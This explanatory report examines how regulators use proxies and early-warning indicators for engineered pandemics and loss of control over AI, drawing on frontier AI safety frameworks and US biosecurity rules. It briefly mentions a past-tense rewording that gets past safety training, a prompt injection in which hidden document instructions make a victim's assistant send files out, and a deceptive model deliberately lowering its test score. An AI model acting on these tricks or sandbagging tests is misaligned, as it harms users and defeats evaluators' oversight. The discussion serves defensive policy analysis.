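# Managing unpredictable dangers through proxies and early-warning indicators: methods and limits, with examples from biosecurity and AI evaluation

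## Why regulators watch proxies when they cannot predict the danger

In risk regulation, a *proxy* is something observable that people measure or regulate in place of a danger they cannot measure. For example, police test drivers' breath for alcohol because no instrument can measure a driver's chance of crashing that night. Governments and companies now use proxies for two dangers that have little or no history: a pandemic that begins with an engineered pathogen, and the loss of human control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Biosecurity, the effort to prevent the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous organisms, has relied on proxies for decades. AI evaluation, which tests what AI systems can do and how they tend to behave, is much younger. In both fields, officials monitor things they can observe, such as laboratory experiments, purchases, test scores and accidents, and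 impose duties based on them.

Some older industries can set limits on risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Such limits make sense where engineers can test components, add up their failure rates and compare the total with a long operating record. Koessler and colleagues judge that risk estimates for the most advanced AI systems are still too unreliable to settle a decision. There is no better record for estimating the risk of an engineered pandemic.

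### The basic terms

An *early-warning indicator* is a proxy that people expect to change before the harm occurs, early enough for someone to act. For example, the water at a river gauge upstream of a town rises hours before it reaches the houses, and those hours are the *lead time*. Safety specialists also distinguish *leading indicators*, which change before the danger arises, from *lagging indicators*, which change only after it has begun. Smoking rates are a leading indicator of lung cancer, while deaths from the disease are a lagging one. A leading indicator that changes too late for anyone to act, such as a gauge that rises two minutes before a flood, is not an early warning.

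A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how a given harm could come about. For example, a householder who works out that a burglar would climb the back fence, try the kitchen window and leave by the side gate learns which window to watch. A *trigger* is an observation that sets off a stated action under a rule fixed in advance, such as the rule that a child with a temperature above 38 °C stays home from school. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) expresses the same idea in business risk terms. Its "key risk indicators" are measurable signals that serve as proxies for risk, and each threshold on such a signal is paired with a minimum level of protection that a developer must have in place once the signal reaches it.

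A smoke detector that sounds over burnt toast gives a *false alarm*, and one that stays silent in a burning house because its battery is flat gives a *miss*. Any real warning scheme will produce some of each, in proportions that depend partly on how common the danger is (its base rate). Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

### Why direct prediction fails

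In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that some of the largest risks from AI are what Nassim Taleb called black swans, events of extreme impact that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples from other fields include the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

The most obvious obstacle to predicting such events is the shortage of past cases. Suppose the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths were 0.3% a year. Fifty years would then pass without one about 86% of the time. If the chance were five times higher, at 1.5% a year, fifty years would still pass without one about 47% of the time. A quiet half-century therefore gives a regulator little evidence about which rate is correct, even on the generous assumption that the rate stayed constant while the technology changed.

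Without past cases to study, an engineer would reason from causes, but the causes of these dangers are only partly understood. Kolt traces them to how technology interacts with commercial incentives, organisations and law, so inspecting any one product would not reveal them. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) add that systems with many interacting parts are prone to cascades. For example, a power cut can take down internet connections, and losing those connections can cause further power cuts. Predictions can also change what they predict. Algorithms that forecast house prices influence the prices at which people buy and sell, and those prices feed into the next forecast.

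Danger is also hard to predict when it comes from adversaries. Unlike a storm, a terrorist or a hacker looks for weak points in the defenses and can study the record of past attacks, which makes that record a poor guide to what they will try next. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, expect malicious users of AI to keep changing their attacks as developers add safeguards. Some of these changes take very little effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

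AI systems can also gain abilities without warning. A model's average error falls fairly smoothly as developers use more data and computing power, but particular skills can improve abruptly. Kolt mentions a model that failed completely at certain logic and mathematics questions, then answered them almost perfectly after longer training alone. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how real these jumps are, but abilities have surprised people in other ways too. Users discovered after release that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, so the models had this ability before anyone looked for it. Researchers also asked a drug-discovery system for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, so testers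 may miss some of its abilities.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how these difficulties combine. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In the estimates cited in the epidemic example above, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic of that size at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median respondent expected no model to do so until after 2030. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 model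 already matched the virologists.

The forecasters were thus wrong by years about an event that anyone could measure. Nobody can check whether the experts were right about the 1.5%, so the figure is no more than informed opinion. A regulator can still use the form of their answer, which ties a judgement about danger to a test score. Once someone has measured the score, the error in the predicted date no longer matters. Kolt's argument leads to a similar conclusion. He wants policymakers to have current information about what AI systems can do, which they could get by measuring the systems themselves, requiring developers to audit and disclose, or protecting and rewarding insiders who come forward.

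### From inputs to harm

Regulators can measure different things depending on how far a danger has developed. Most threat models in biosecurity and AI follow the same sequence. Inputs and a development process produce a capability, then someone or something with that capability behaves in a way that leads to a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) and eventually to harm.

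| Link | Example in AI | Example in biosecurity | What the observer still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and development process | Computing power and data for a new model | A DNA order, or a plan for a risky experiment | Whether anything dangerous will come of it |
| Capability | A high score on a virology troubleshooting test | A laboratory's ability to make a pathogen spread more easily | Whether anyone will use it, and for what |
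| Behaviour | A model attempts something outside its assigned task | A customer splits an order to avoid screening | Whether the attempt would get past real defences |
| Near miss | A model breaks into an outside database and does no lasting damage | A worker inhales a pathogen and infects nobody | How much of the escape was luck |
| Harm | A cyberattack shuts down a hospital | An outbreak | How far it will spread |

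Indicators further down the chain tell an observer more about the harm but leave less time to act. Koessler and colleagues describe this trade-off for the early links. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easy to measure and to forecast before training starts, but they call it a "very imperfect proxy for risk". A model's capabilities are closer to the harm but take more effort to test. A direct estimate of the harm's likelihood and severity would be best, if anyone could produce a reliable one.

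A proxy can mislead at each step between the measurement and the harm. Whether a capability leads to harm depends on how many people want to do damage, their skill, their access to the model, and how well society has prepared. A capability score also does not establish how a system will behave. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which developers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as the others on standard tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

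Events also don't always follow this chain. Harm can occur without a near miss first, and people can gain a capability without ever handling the inputs. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA on application. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites. The people who downloaded the weights had the capability, and a regulator watching only for large training projects would have had no reason to notice them. A scheme that watches several links is therefore safer than one that relies on a single link, even if that link is measured well.

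### Acting too early or too late

The trade-off along the chain presents regulators with a choice that is much older than AI. David Collingridge, whom Kolt quotes, described it for technology in general: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, the technology is embedded in the economy and change has become slow and expensive. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the version that AI policymakers face an evidence dilemma. Responding prematurely may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may expose society to serious harm.

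Waiting for better evidence can be risky. Kolt and colleagues argue that for dangers that spread, the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders does the most good while a pandemic is still small and poorly understood. Once the disease is everywhere, officials know far more, but the closure achieves little. The analogy supports early action only where early action works, and early action can also do harm. Kolt notes that some lockdowns inadvertently harmed people by reducing access to health care, and he rejects pursuing safety regardless of the drawbacks. Where nobody can assign probabilities, he prefers to give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing policies. This helps rank the policies but doesn't settle when to act.

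Proxies partly solve this problem because regulators can strengthen their response as evidence grows. A weak early signal may justify a light, reversible duty, such as a report or a further test, while more burdensome measures wait for a signal closer to harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies much more on light duties. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, the law lets AI companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. Each disclosure adds evidence that could support a stricter rule later.

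Triggers also save time. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. If officials agree on a rule beforehand, they don't have to start that process when the warning arrives. The dilemma remains, however, because whoever sets the trigger has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

### Where to look and what to allow

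A regulator can use a proxy as a *filter*, to decide where to look, or as a *permission*, to decide what may go ahead. An airport metal detector is a filter. When it beeps, staff search the passenger, and most of the people they search still board their flights. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is a permission, since a driver over the limit may not drive even if she feels steady.

Errors have different consequences when a proxy serves as a filter than when it decides permission. A false alarm from a filter wastes an inspector's time, but a false alarm in a permission decision can block a useful medicine or product. With a filter, misses are the greater worry because nobody rechecks what it lets through. A filter can therefore be crude as long as it is cheap to run and catches nearly everything of concern, while a permission decision needs a proxy much more closely tied to the harm.

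*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) proposes using training compute only as an initial filter, to pick out the AI models that deserve scrutiny and spare the far larger number that are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Capability tests would then determine which protections a developer needs, apart from a few precautions that apply from the start. Koessler and colleagues would let a developer proceed if its model falls below the capability threshold, or if the model is above it and adequate safeguards are in place.

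Once a filter exists, people tend to treat whatever passes it as safe, so a rule about where to look can become a rule about what to allow without anyone deciding that it should. Bengio and colleagues make a related point that when a team searches an AI model for flaws, finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or time.

The designer of a proxy-based scheme has to choose what to watch, set the level that triggers action, check that the proxy moves with the danger, notice when it stops doing so, and act on warnings. These steps do not always happen in that order. If a check fails, the designer often has to return to the threat model and choose a new proxy.

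## Choosing what to watch

The usual way to find warning signs of a feared outcome is to write out a threat model, mark the steps that must occur before the harm, and identify which of those steps leave an observable trace.

In its safety framework, which explains how it will handle severe risks, Meta describes a scenario in which criminals use AI to steal sensitive data from a company. The AI system breaks into a well-defended network, gains wider access rights, moves from machine to machine, finds the valuable files and copies them out, perhaps for much less than a criminal would pay for the same service on the black market. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the scenario.

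Some of these steps have substitutes. A thief can enter the network with a deceptive email, a bought password or a flaw in outdated software, so counting only deceptive emails would miss a thief who bought a password. But every theft requires copying the files out, so unusual outgoing traffic is a better thing to watch. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation do this kind of analysis with *fault trees*, which work backwards from a failure to the events that could have led to it, and *event trees*, which work forwards from a first event to its possible consequences. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends similar methods for AI.

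A trace is only useful to someone who can see it. The company's staff can monitor outgoing traffic, but a regulator can't unless the company shares the data. The traffic also reveals a theft only once it is under way, and it doesn't show whether AI is making theft easier in general. To learn that, a designer needs to know which steps hold thieves back today. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) calls these steps bottlenecks. The researchers assembled a set of representative attacks, then used data on real attacks and expert interviews to find the stages that give attackers the most trouble. They also asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. If deceptive emails already work, a language model that writes slightly better ones may change little compared with one that does a job for which gangs now have to hire a rare specialist.

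The risk from a type of attack depends on how many people try it as well as how difficult it is. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, each of which combines the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In the simplest case, the expected damage is the product of these four numbers. Suppose 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, one attempt in twenty succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $50 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of gangs and their success rate, the expected damage would rise to $200 million a year, but a test of how well AI breaks into networks would give direct evidence only about the success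 rate.

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate, for one of the nine scenarios, how these quantities would change as AI systems scored higher on hacking tests. They also used language models as stand-ins for experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chances of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but the rough pattern is still a reason to watch attackers as well as AI systems.

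### The canaries method

A threat model of data theft can draw on a long record of thefts, but a threat model of a kind of AI that nobody has built has to rely on what experts believe about how it would be developed. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to collect those beliefs and extract warning signs from them. The title refers to the birds that coal miners used to warn them of bad air. Intelligence agencies use a related method, called indications and warning, in which they list the preparations an enemy would have to make before an attack.

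The organisers first ask experts from several fields about milestones on the way to the event, limiting each expert's questions to his or her own field. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the path to human-level AI, but can explain where today's methods fail. A psychologist can point to human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone, so that "forgets old skills when it learns new ones" becomes "learns new skills without forgetting". Cremer and Whittlestone suggest collecting milestones through interviews, then surveying a larger group to see which ones most experts accept.

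Next, the experts join the milestones in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they can't agree. A survey that only asks for dates doesn't show how experts think a breakthrough will come about, and two experts who both expect it in 2040 may have entirely different routes in mind.

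Finally, the experts identify the canaries, which are the nodes on which many paths depend. Some have many outgoing arrows, much as learning to read opens up most other school subjects. Others are bottlenecks, which every path to some later node must pass through. Cremer and Whittlestone would set a low bar for including a canary, since they consider it better to spend a little too much on monitoring than to miss a major development.

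Their first example is voter manipulation. They would interview people who run online political campaigns about the technical obstacles that limit their influence. For illustration, they assume the answer is that automated accounts converse so badly that voters notice and leave the chat. Specialists in language software would then work with experts in how children and animals acquire language to map the milestones on the way to a more convincing bot. One canary might be sentiment analysis, which is software's ability to detect the mood of a text.

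The second illustration is about AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. Cremer and Whittlestone based it on Cremer's interviews with 25 experts about the limitations of current methods. From the resulting graph, they chose three candidate canaries. The first was the ability to represent the separate elements of a situation and recombine them, which they thought would support grammar and mathematical reasoning. The second was a flexible memory that a system can update as it learns. The third was the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions.

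No group of experts drew the graph in either case. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the second one by themselves, and they call it far from definitive. The illustrations therefore show how the procedure works but don't test whether its warnings come true. The method also assumes some delay between a canary and the event, but one breakthrough could make the remaining advances possible very quickly. A good map might also speed up the development it is supposed to warn of, because researchers could use it to decide what to work on next.

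### Compute, capability and risk

A milestone such as "flexible memory" is still too vague to regulate. For AI models, the quantities that regulators and companies discuss most often are training compute, capability and estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds on each and conclude that they serve different purposes.

| Threshold on | Closeness to harm | Reliability of measurement | What it should decide |
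|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Farthest, since compute affects capability and capability affects risk | High, and possible to forecast before training | Which models need closer scrutiny and a few early precautions |
| Capability | Closer, but attackers and defences also matter | Lower than for compute, higher than for risk | Whether a developer must add safeguards before going ahead |
| Estimated risk | Closest, since it covers the likelihood and severity of the harm itself | Low | Where to set capability thresholds, as one consideration among several |

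In this arrangement, a risk threshold mostly serves to set the capability threshold. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, for instance how far an AI system may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. An analyst then uses a risk model to trace the paths from the system's abilities to that damage and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The developer tests for that level of ability, so it doesn't need a new risk estimate for every decision.

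Starting from risk lets companies measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. A company that sets its capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more danger from hacking than from biology without noticing. But companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates, and the risks are uncertain enough to let them. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues discuss assigning the steps of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent and releasing it, to separate assessors, so that it is harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate. When they wrote in 2024, companies mostly considered whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and gave little attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

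### Pairing danger with protection

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* adds a *key control indicator*, which measures how well a developer's protections work, to check that they meet the minimum required by a key risk indicator. In its fictional example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must protect the model at security level 3 on a published scale of protection against theft. This is meant to keep the yearly risk of around $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

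Once a regulator has chosen the acceptable risk and the test score, the risk model determines the minimum protection. To halve the acceptable risk, the regulator would have to require more protection or act at a lower score. If the developer can't reach the required level of protection, it has to pause development until it can. Control indicators can cover different kinds of protection, such as how hard it is to steal the model or how often users get round its safeguards. For models capable of serious harm, the framework also calls for positive evidence that they will not cause it, though by its own account nobody had demonstrated a method that gave strong assurance as of early 2025.

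Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* contrasts the numerical limits used in industries such as nuclear power with practice in AI, where developers mostly watch for a loosely defined condition that may or may not lead to a loosely defined action.

Risk indicators can also track changes outside the model, because the risk from a model can grow while the model stays the same. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* calls for external indicators such as a rise in criminals' use of language models or the arrival of new software tools that make existing models more useful to them. Stelling and colleagues assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria. On monitoring changes in risk outside the model, ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50%, partly because it considers its own progress in speeding up machine-learning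 research, and Meta scored 25% for recognising that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse.

Control indicators were also weak. No developer scored above 10% on measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them succeed. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also measure distance from an ideal that the assessors' own organisation, SaferAI, had proposed, and some documents have since changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version the assessors had scored. Even so, a developer that tracks only its own model's test results will not notice a rise in the number of capable thieves.

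### Tests for a good proxy

*Training Compute Thresholds* lists six features that make compute useful to a regulator. Five of them apply to almost any proxy, with small changes. The sixth is that compute rises with a developer's budget, so regulation based on it spares small companies. That feature is more about fairness than warning, so for early warning it makes sense to replace it with specificity.

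A good proxy should be causally linked to the harm. Umbrella sales and road accidents both rise when it rains, but selling fewer umbrellas would not make the roads safer. Such a correlation may be good enough for a filter as long as conditions stay the same. It is a poor basis for deciding what to permit, because a developer could change the proxy without reducing the danger.

The proxy should also be *early* enough to leave time for a response, and *measurable* at reasonable cost, with different people getting the same answer. An outsider should be able to *verify* it, since the organisation that reports the figure often has a stake in it. It should be *hard to fake*, because people who are judged by a measure begin to aim at it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. Ideally, the only way to improve the reading is to reduce the danger. Lastly, it should be *specific*, rising with the danger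 in question but not with most harmless activity.

These tests can conflict, because the indicators most closely linked to the harm tend to leave the least time to act. Data theft is a convenient example because it has plausible proxies at different distances from the harm. Three candidates are the training compute of new AI models, a model's score on a hacking test such as Cybench, and the number of attempted data thefts that AI companies find in their customer usage records. A designer might score each proxy against these tests as follows, with 2 for a clear pass, 1 for a partial pass and 0 for a failure.

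| Test | Training compute | Hacking test score | Attempts in usage records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally linked | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Early | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Measurable | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Verifiable by an outsider | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Costly to fake | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Compute does well on the practical tests. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the computers can confirm it without seeing the model. Evading a limit by cutting compute normally makes the model less capable. But compute is linked to theft only through a long chain of imperfect correlations, and the same amount could produce a model that is good at hacking or one that is good at translation. A stricter designer might also rate compute lower on resistance to evasion, since better algorithms can achieve the same capability with less of it.

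The hacking test measures the danger more directly, but nobody can run it until a model exists. Small changes in a task's wording can alter the result considerably. *Training Compute Thresholds* also warns that companies can choose which tests to run, and that a company or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the score. Outsiders need access to the model to check the score.

Usage records are the most direct evidence that thieves are using AI, but this evidence appears only after the thefts have begun. Only the AI company sees the records, and it can lower the count of detected cases by looking less carefully. Thieves can also lower the count by disguising their requests or running a downloaded model on their own computers.

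The totals are misleading as a ranking. Compute has the highest total, but it fails the two tests of whether a proxy relates to data theft at all, and points for convenience can't make up for that. Compute is still a sensible filter, but a hacking test is a better basis for deciding whether to release a model, and usage records can show whether the threat model was right.

### Several proxies, one blind spot

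Since no single proxy passes every test, it makes sense to use several. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests combining compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users, to catch the most widely used ones. Combining proxies can greatly reduce the number of missed dangers. Suppose each of three proxies misses a real danger 20% of the time, and their misses are unrelated. All three will miss the same danger only 0.8% of the time. However, using more proxies can also produce more false alarms. If each proxy raises one in 10% of harmless cases, these are also unrelated, and any one alarm is enough to trigger action, about 27% of harmless cases will trigger it. A designer can limit the disruption by letting a single warning trigger only a minor step, such as another test, and requiring two or more warnings for anything more demanding.

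The 0.8% figure holds only if the misses are independent, and proxies drawn from the same threat model often share its mistakes. All three candidates for data theft are based on the assumption that the thief asks a powerful AI model for help. A thief could instead hide instructions in a document that tell the victim's own AI assistant to send the files out when it reads them. This might require no hacking skill and no account with an AI company. The combined chance of a miss would then be much closer to 20% than to 0.8%, and could exceed 20%, because none of the proxies covers this method.

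Once someone has described a path like this, a designer can add a proxy for it. Paths that nobody has described are a harder problem. Koessler and colleagues think it is extremely difficult to build a complete risk model for any complex technology, especially one with as many uses as AI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an example from biology. An analyst might assume that a model can help make a weapon only through knowledge it acquired in training, and test for that knowledge. Once models could take in very long documents, a user could supply the knowledge instead, so a model that the test showed to lack it might still be able to help.

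The framework addresses this with open-ended red teaming, in which testers search a model for dangers without a list of what to look for. If they find one, the developer revises the threat model and chooses new indicators. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and all scored 10% or less on that criterion. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA came closest, with brief references to testing that might reveal new or emerging risks.

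Red teaming still depends on the testers' imagination, but a measure taken close to the harm depends on it less. For example, the number of stolen databases on sale in criminal markets would tend to rise however the thieves got in, even by a route no analyst had considered. The signal would come late and would not reveal the route, but a regulator could learn from it that the other indicators had failed to detect something.

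## Biosecurity: regulating organisms, experiments and DNA orders

Biosecurity regulators started with a list of dangerous organisms, a proxy that is easy to check, and added other proxies as they found out what the list missed. US agencies now also watch which experiments scientists plan, which DNA sequences laboratories order, and which animal influenza viruses seem most able to spread among people.

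### Lists of dangerous organisms

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors could only charge him with fraud for how he placed the order. Congress responded in 1996 by restricting transfers of the most dangerous organisms and toxins, which officials call *select agents*. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it also restricted possession. The select agent list has several dozen entries, including the plague and anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus.

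A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must register with the government, admit inspectors, limit access to people whose backgrounds the FBI has checked, and report any theft, loss or release. It is usually obvious whether these duties apply, because an inspector who finds plague bacteria in a freezer doesn't have to work out what the owner intended or how likely an outbreak is. Unlike most of the newer US rules, these duties apply regardless of who funds the research.

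The list can only include organisms already recognised as dangerous. The SARS virus killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003, but US officials did not add it to the list until 2012. They have to review the list at least every two years. A faster review would shorten such delays, but it would not help with an organism that nobody has seen before, such as one engineered from a harmless, unlisted microbe.

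Regulators also can't use a list of organisms to tell a careful owner from a malicious one. The anthrax letters caused 22 infections and five deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax legitimately at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. A later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the government already knew which organism to worry about and which laboratories had it, but this did not prevent the attack.

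### From organisms to experiments

In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had unintentionally made mousepox deadlier. The virus does not infect people and was not a select agent. The researchers had altered it hoping to control wild mice by making them infertile, but the altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones.

The case influenced a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. In *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, the committee named seven kinds of experiment that deserve review before they begin. Current US policy also has seven categories. The virologist Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them were already in the Fink report.

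| Fink report, 2004 | US policy, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making a vaccine ineffective | Disrupting immunity or the effect of an immunisation |
| Making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs | Making an agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect |
| Helping a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection | Included in the category above |
| Making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent | Enhancing an agent's harmful consequences |
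| Making a pathogen spread more easily | Increasing an agent's stability, transmissibility or ability to disseminate |
| Changing which hosts a pathogen can infect | Changing which hosts or tissues an agent can infect |
| Enabling an agent's use as a weapon | No separate category |
| No separate category | Making people, animals or plants more susceptible |
| No separate category | Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent |

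The government adopted the idea in 2012, but only for 15 listed organisms and toxins. An experiment came under review if it involved one of the 15 and was likely to have one of seven listed effects. The mousepox experiment would not have come under review, because mousepox was not on this list either.

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Work that gives an organism a new or stronger ability is called *gain-of-function* research. The US government paused funding for some of it in 2014, and in 2017 replaced the pause with a review panel for experiments expected to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complains that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The count alone doesn't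 show whether few experiments were dangerous or officials failed to refer the dangerous ones.

A policy of May 2024 combined the two approaches. One part covered *dual-use research of concern*, meaning legitimate work that others could readily misuse. It paired a much longer list of organisms with a list of experimental outcomes. The other part covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and depended on what an experiment was likely to produce. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff interpreted the policy, describe it as introduced and then quickly rescinded. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, though they took more than fourteen months.

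### The research rule in force in late 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), defines risk by the expected result of the research. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes in the table, and is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. Research on any organism can qualify. The policy describes this as a shift from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, although part of the 2024 policy already worked this way. The select agent rules remain in force.

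Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition. A new independent review body examines research that only might produce one of the outcomes, and the scientists have to change the experiment to keep it outside the prohibited category. For example, a team studying how a bird flu virus responds to a new drug can't receive federal money if it plans to breed a resistant strain that could cause a serious epidemic. If resistance might arise as a side effect, the team must submit a plan to prevent it.

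A rule based on results can cover a dangerous experiment on an organism that nobody has listed, but someone has to predict the result. The policy requires review when relevant experts judge that a dangerous result has a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Before the mousepox experiment, reasonable experts might have put its result in either group. To limit the damage from wrong predictions, the policy requires scientists whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition to stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The organism already exists by then, so this requirement may prevent further experiments but not the creation of the first dangerous strain.

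Several of the outcomes are also common in ordinary biology. For example, researchers often change the host range of human viruses by adapting them to infect mice, so that they can test drugs. Only the second condition, about serious consequences for society, separates this routine work from the work the policy aims to stop. ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces complex and subjective rules with "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. Even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

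Vague wording matters more because scientists assess their own proposals first, and they have a stake in answering "no", since a "yes" means delay or refusal. The U.S. Government policy counters this with checks by the scientist's institution and the funding agency, and lets the review body audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. The policy only encourages laboratories without federal money to follow equivalent procedures. It does not prohibit purely computational work, such as designing a new organism in software, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that US officials have listed as a concern.

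The policy did not restart the suspended research immediately. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the executive order's suspension in force for projects that officials have flagged as potentially dangerous, including any that reviewers would eventually approve, until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The review body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives 120 days for the guidance in one place, which ended on 17 November, and 180 days in another, which runs into January 2027.

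NIH is also moving away from another old proxy for risk, the use of recombinant or synthetic DNA. Its biosafety guidelines have depended on this technique for nearly fifty years, but it is only a rough guide to risk because a natural virus can be as dangerous as one that a scientist has altered. A draft published in August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend the guidelines to all biological hazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

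### Screening DNA orders

Rules about experiments depend on scientists disclosing their plans, which a terrorist would not do. But someone who wants to build a pathogen might have to buy DNA. A customer sends a supplier a genetic sequence as text, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about this trade to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily, and federal policy followed in a series of reactive steps.

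Screening flags DNA orders for further investigation. A match with a dangerous sequence doesn't show that the customer is dangerous, because vaccine developers order such sequences too. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, explains that when the software finds a sequence of concern, the company usually investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

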